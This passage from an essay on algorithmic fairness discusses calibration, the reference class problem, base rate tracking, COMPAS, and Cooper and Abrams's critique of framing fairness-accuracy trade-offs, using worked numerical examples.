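The score is calibrated for each race, each age and each combination of the two. But the average probability is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a White woman aged 20, seems to have a probability of 80% if we group her by race or by age, 67.5% if we group her by gender, and 70% if we use all three traits. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group to use, and Hu notes that people who say calibrated scores "mean the same thing" rarely argue that it is.

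Calibrating for more groups helps, but no imperfect score can be calibrated for every possible group. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could use that group's outcome rate directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

The Bayes-optimal score is a partial answer because it is calibrated for every group that the observed features can identify. In Hu's example, using sex as well as race and age would lower the squared loss by 0.0225. A developer who keeps looking for such improvements will give Emily a score that reflects all the available data about her, which calibration by race doesn't ensure. But her score could still change if someone measured a new feature.

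### Is calibration even necessary?

Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, denies that calibration within groups is enough to make a model fair. In his example, which Hu discusses, an insurer gives drivers with good credit a risk score of 5% and those with bad credit a score of 10%. Young drivers actually have a 3.75% risk of an accident whatever their credit. Older drivers have a 2.5% risk if their credit is good and a 5% risk if it is bad. If there are equal numbers of drivers in each of the four combinations of age and credit, both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%.

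The scores aren't calibrated within age groups. Young drivers are riskier than old drivers among those with a score of 5%, but less risky among those with a score of 10%. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because these differences cancel out. Hu doubts this because the insurer divides young drivers by their credit, which has nothing to do with their accidents. Hu's judgement seems better, since a young driver with bad credit would have twice the score of an equally safe one with good credit, and an error in another young driver's favour wouldn't make up for that.

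Eva's alternative to calibration, base rate tracking, requires the groups' average scores to differ by as much as their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that it is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds. A short calculation shows why. Let m₁ and m₀ again be the average scores of people with and without the outcome. If these are the same in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by

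(base rate of a − base rate of b) × (m₁ − m₀)

Base rate tracking requires this to equal the difference in base rates. If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1, which means perfect prediction. Replacing calibration with this weaker requirement therefore doesn't avoid the conflict over error rates.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also doubts that fairness requires calibration. He argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

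### Is it good news that training produces calibration?

Liu and colleagues cautiously conclude from their excess-risk theorem that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for tasks where we would be content to use unconstrained learning. If a developer who only tries to predict well ends up with nearly calibrated scores, then requiring calibration adds little to requiring good prediction.

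This is reassuring to someone persuaded by the coin example, because the developer can meet the one plausible statistical requirement without giving up accuracy, and can concentrate on better data and features. It changes nothing for someone who objects to jailing people on the basis of statistical predictions, since an ordinary model would have produced calibrated scores anyway. So the approximate calibration of COMPAS by race is weak evidence that its developers took special care to be fair.

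A calibration check is more informative when a score fails it, because a score that violates sufficiency must be systematically wrong for some people. A score that passes can still have many problems. Giving everyone their group's average passes, as does the neighbourhood score, and a score trained on biased ratings can pass too. An auditor should therefore check calibration, but should still look for other problems if the score passes.

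Calibration also doesn't measure what people do with the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using COMPAS to offer defendants helpful services instead of detaining them. The scores and error rates would be the same, but a false positive would give someone help they didn't need instead of sending them to jail. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so any assessment of harm has to include the organisations that use them.

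### Is accuracy a neutral starting point?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to how researchers pose the question. They compare the usual approach to a company deciding how many cars and planes to build from a fixed supply of steel, where more of one means less of the other. Researchers who take this approach usually speak of the "cost of fairness", though they could just as reasonably speak of the "cost of accuracy". The usual phrase implies that accuracy needs no defence and that anyone who wants fairness must justify the lost accuracy.

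In the invented population, requiring equal selection rates lowers accuracy from 75.5% to 71.5% and closes a 40-point gap in those rates. We could instead start from the rule with equal selection rates and say that gaining four points of accuracy opens a 40-point gap. Both descriptions compare the same two rules, and the mathematics doesn't favour either. The theorems use the best unconstrained score as their baseline, but that doesn't make it the morally neutral choice.

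Cooper and Abrams also claim that the language of optimisation rules out fairness and accuracy supporting each other, which goes too far. If the most accurate rule already satisfies a fairness criterion, adding that criterion as a constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. If a model is short of the Pareto frontier, optimisation methods can find one that is both fairer and more accurate.

Cooper and Abrams's strongest objection concerns biased records. If past discrimination shaped the records, part of any measured loss of accuracy comes only from the model not repeating that discrimination. They call such a trade-off between fairness and unfairness "tautological".

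They concede that the mathematical proofs may be sound, and the proofs don't depend on biased records. In the coin example, the labels are correct and nobody has suffered discrimination, yet equal error rates still require worse predictions. When records are accurate and base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates independence. The objection therefore doesn't remove the conflict between these criteria and good prediction. It does show that a measured loss of accuracy isn't necessarily a real loss for society. Establishing a real loss requires separate evidence that the records are right and that the errors have been weighed properly.

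Cooper and Abrams also see a problem with collecting more data about the group with worse predictions, a remedy that many computer scientists recommend. Such groups are often under more surveillance already, and some information, such as whether someone is transgender, is riskier for some people to disclose than for others. They suggest asking how much extra surveillance is acceptable for a given gain in fairness, and whether a few good features would be enough, as income alone would be in the lending example.

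They also criticise the bail study for counting only immediate effects. If detaining someone makes that person more likely to be arrested later, a rule that prevents the most crime this year may not do so over ten years. Checking calibration or accuracy on past records would not reveal this, because both checks compare scores with outcomes that have already happened.
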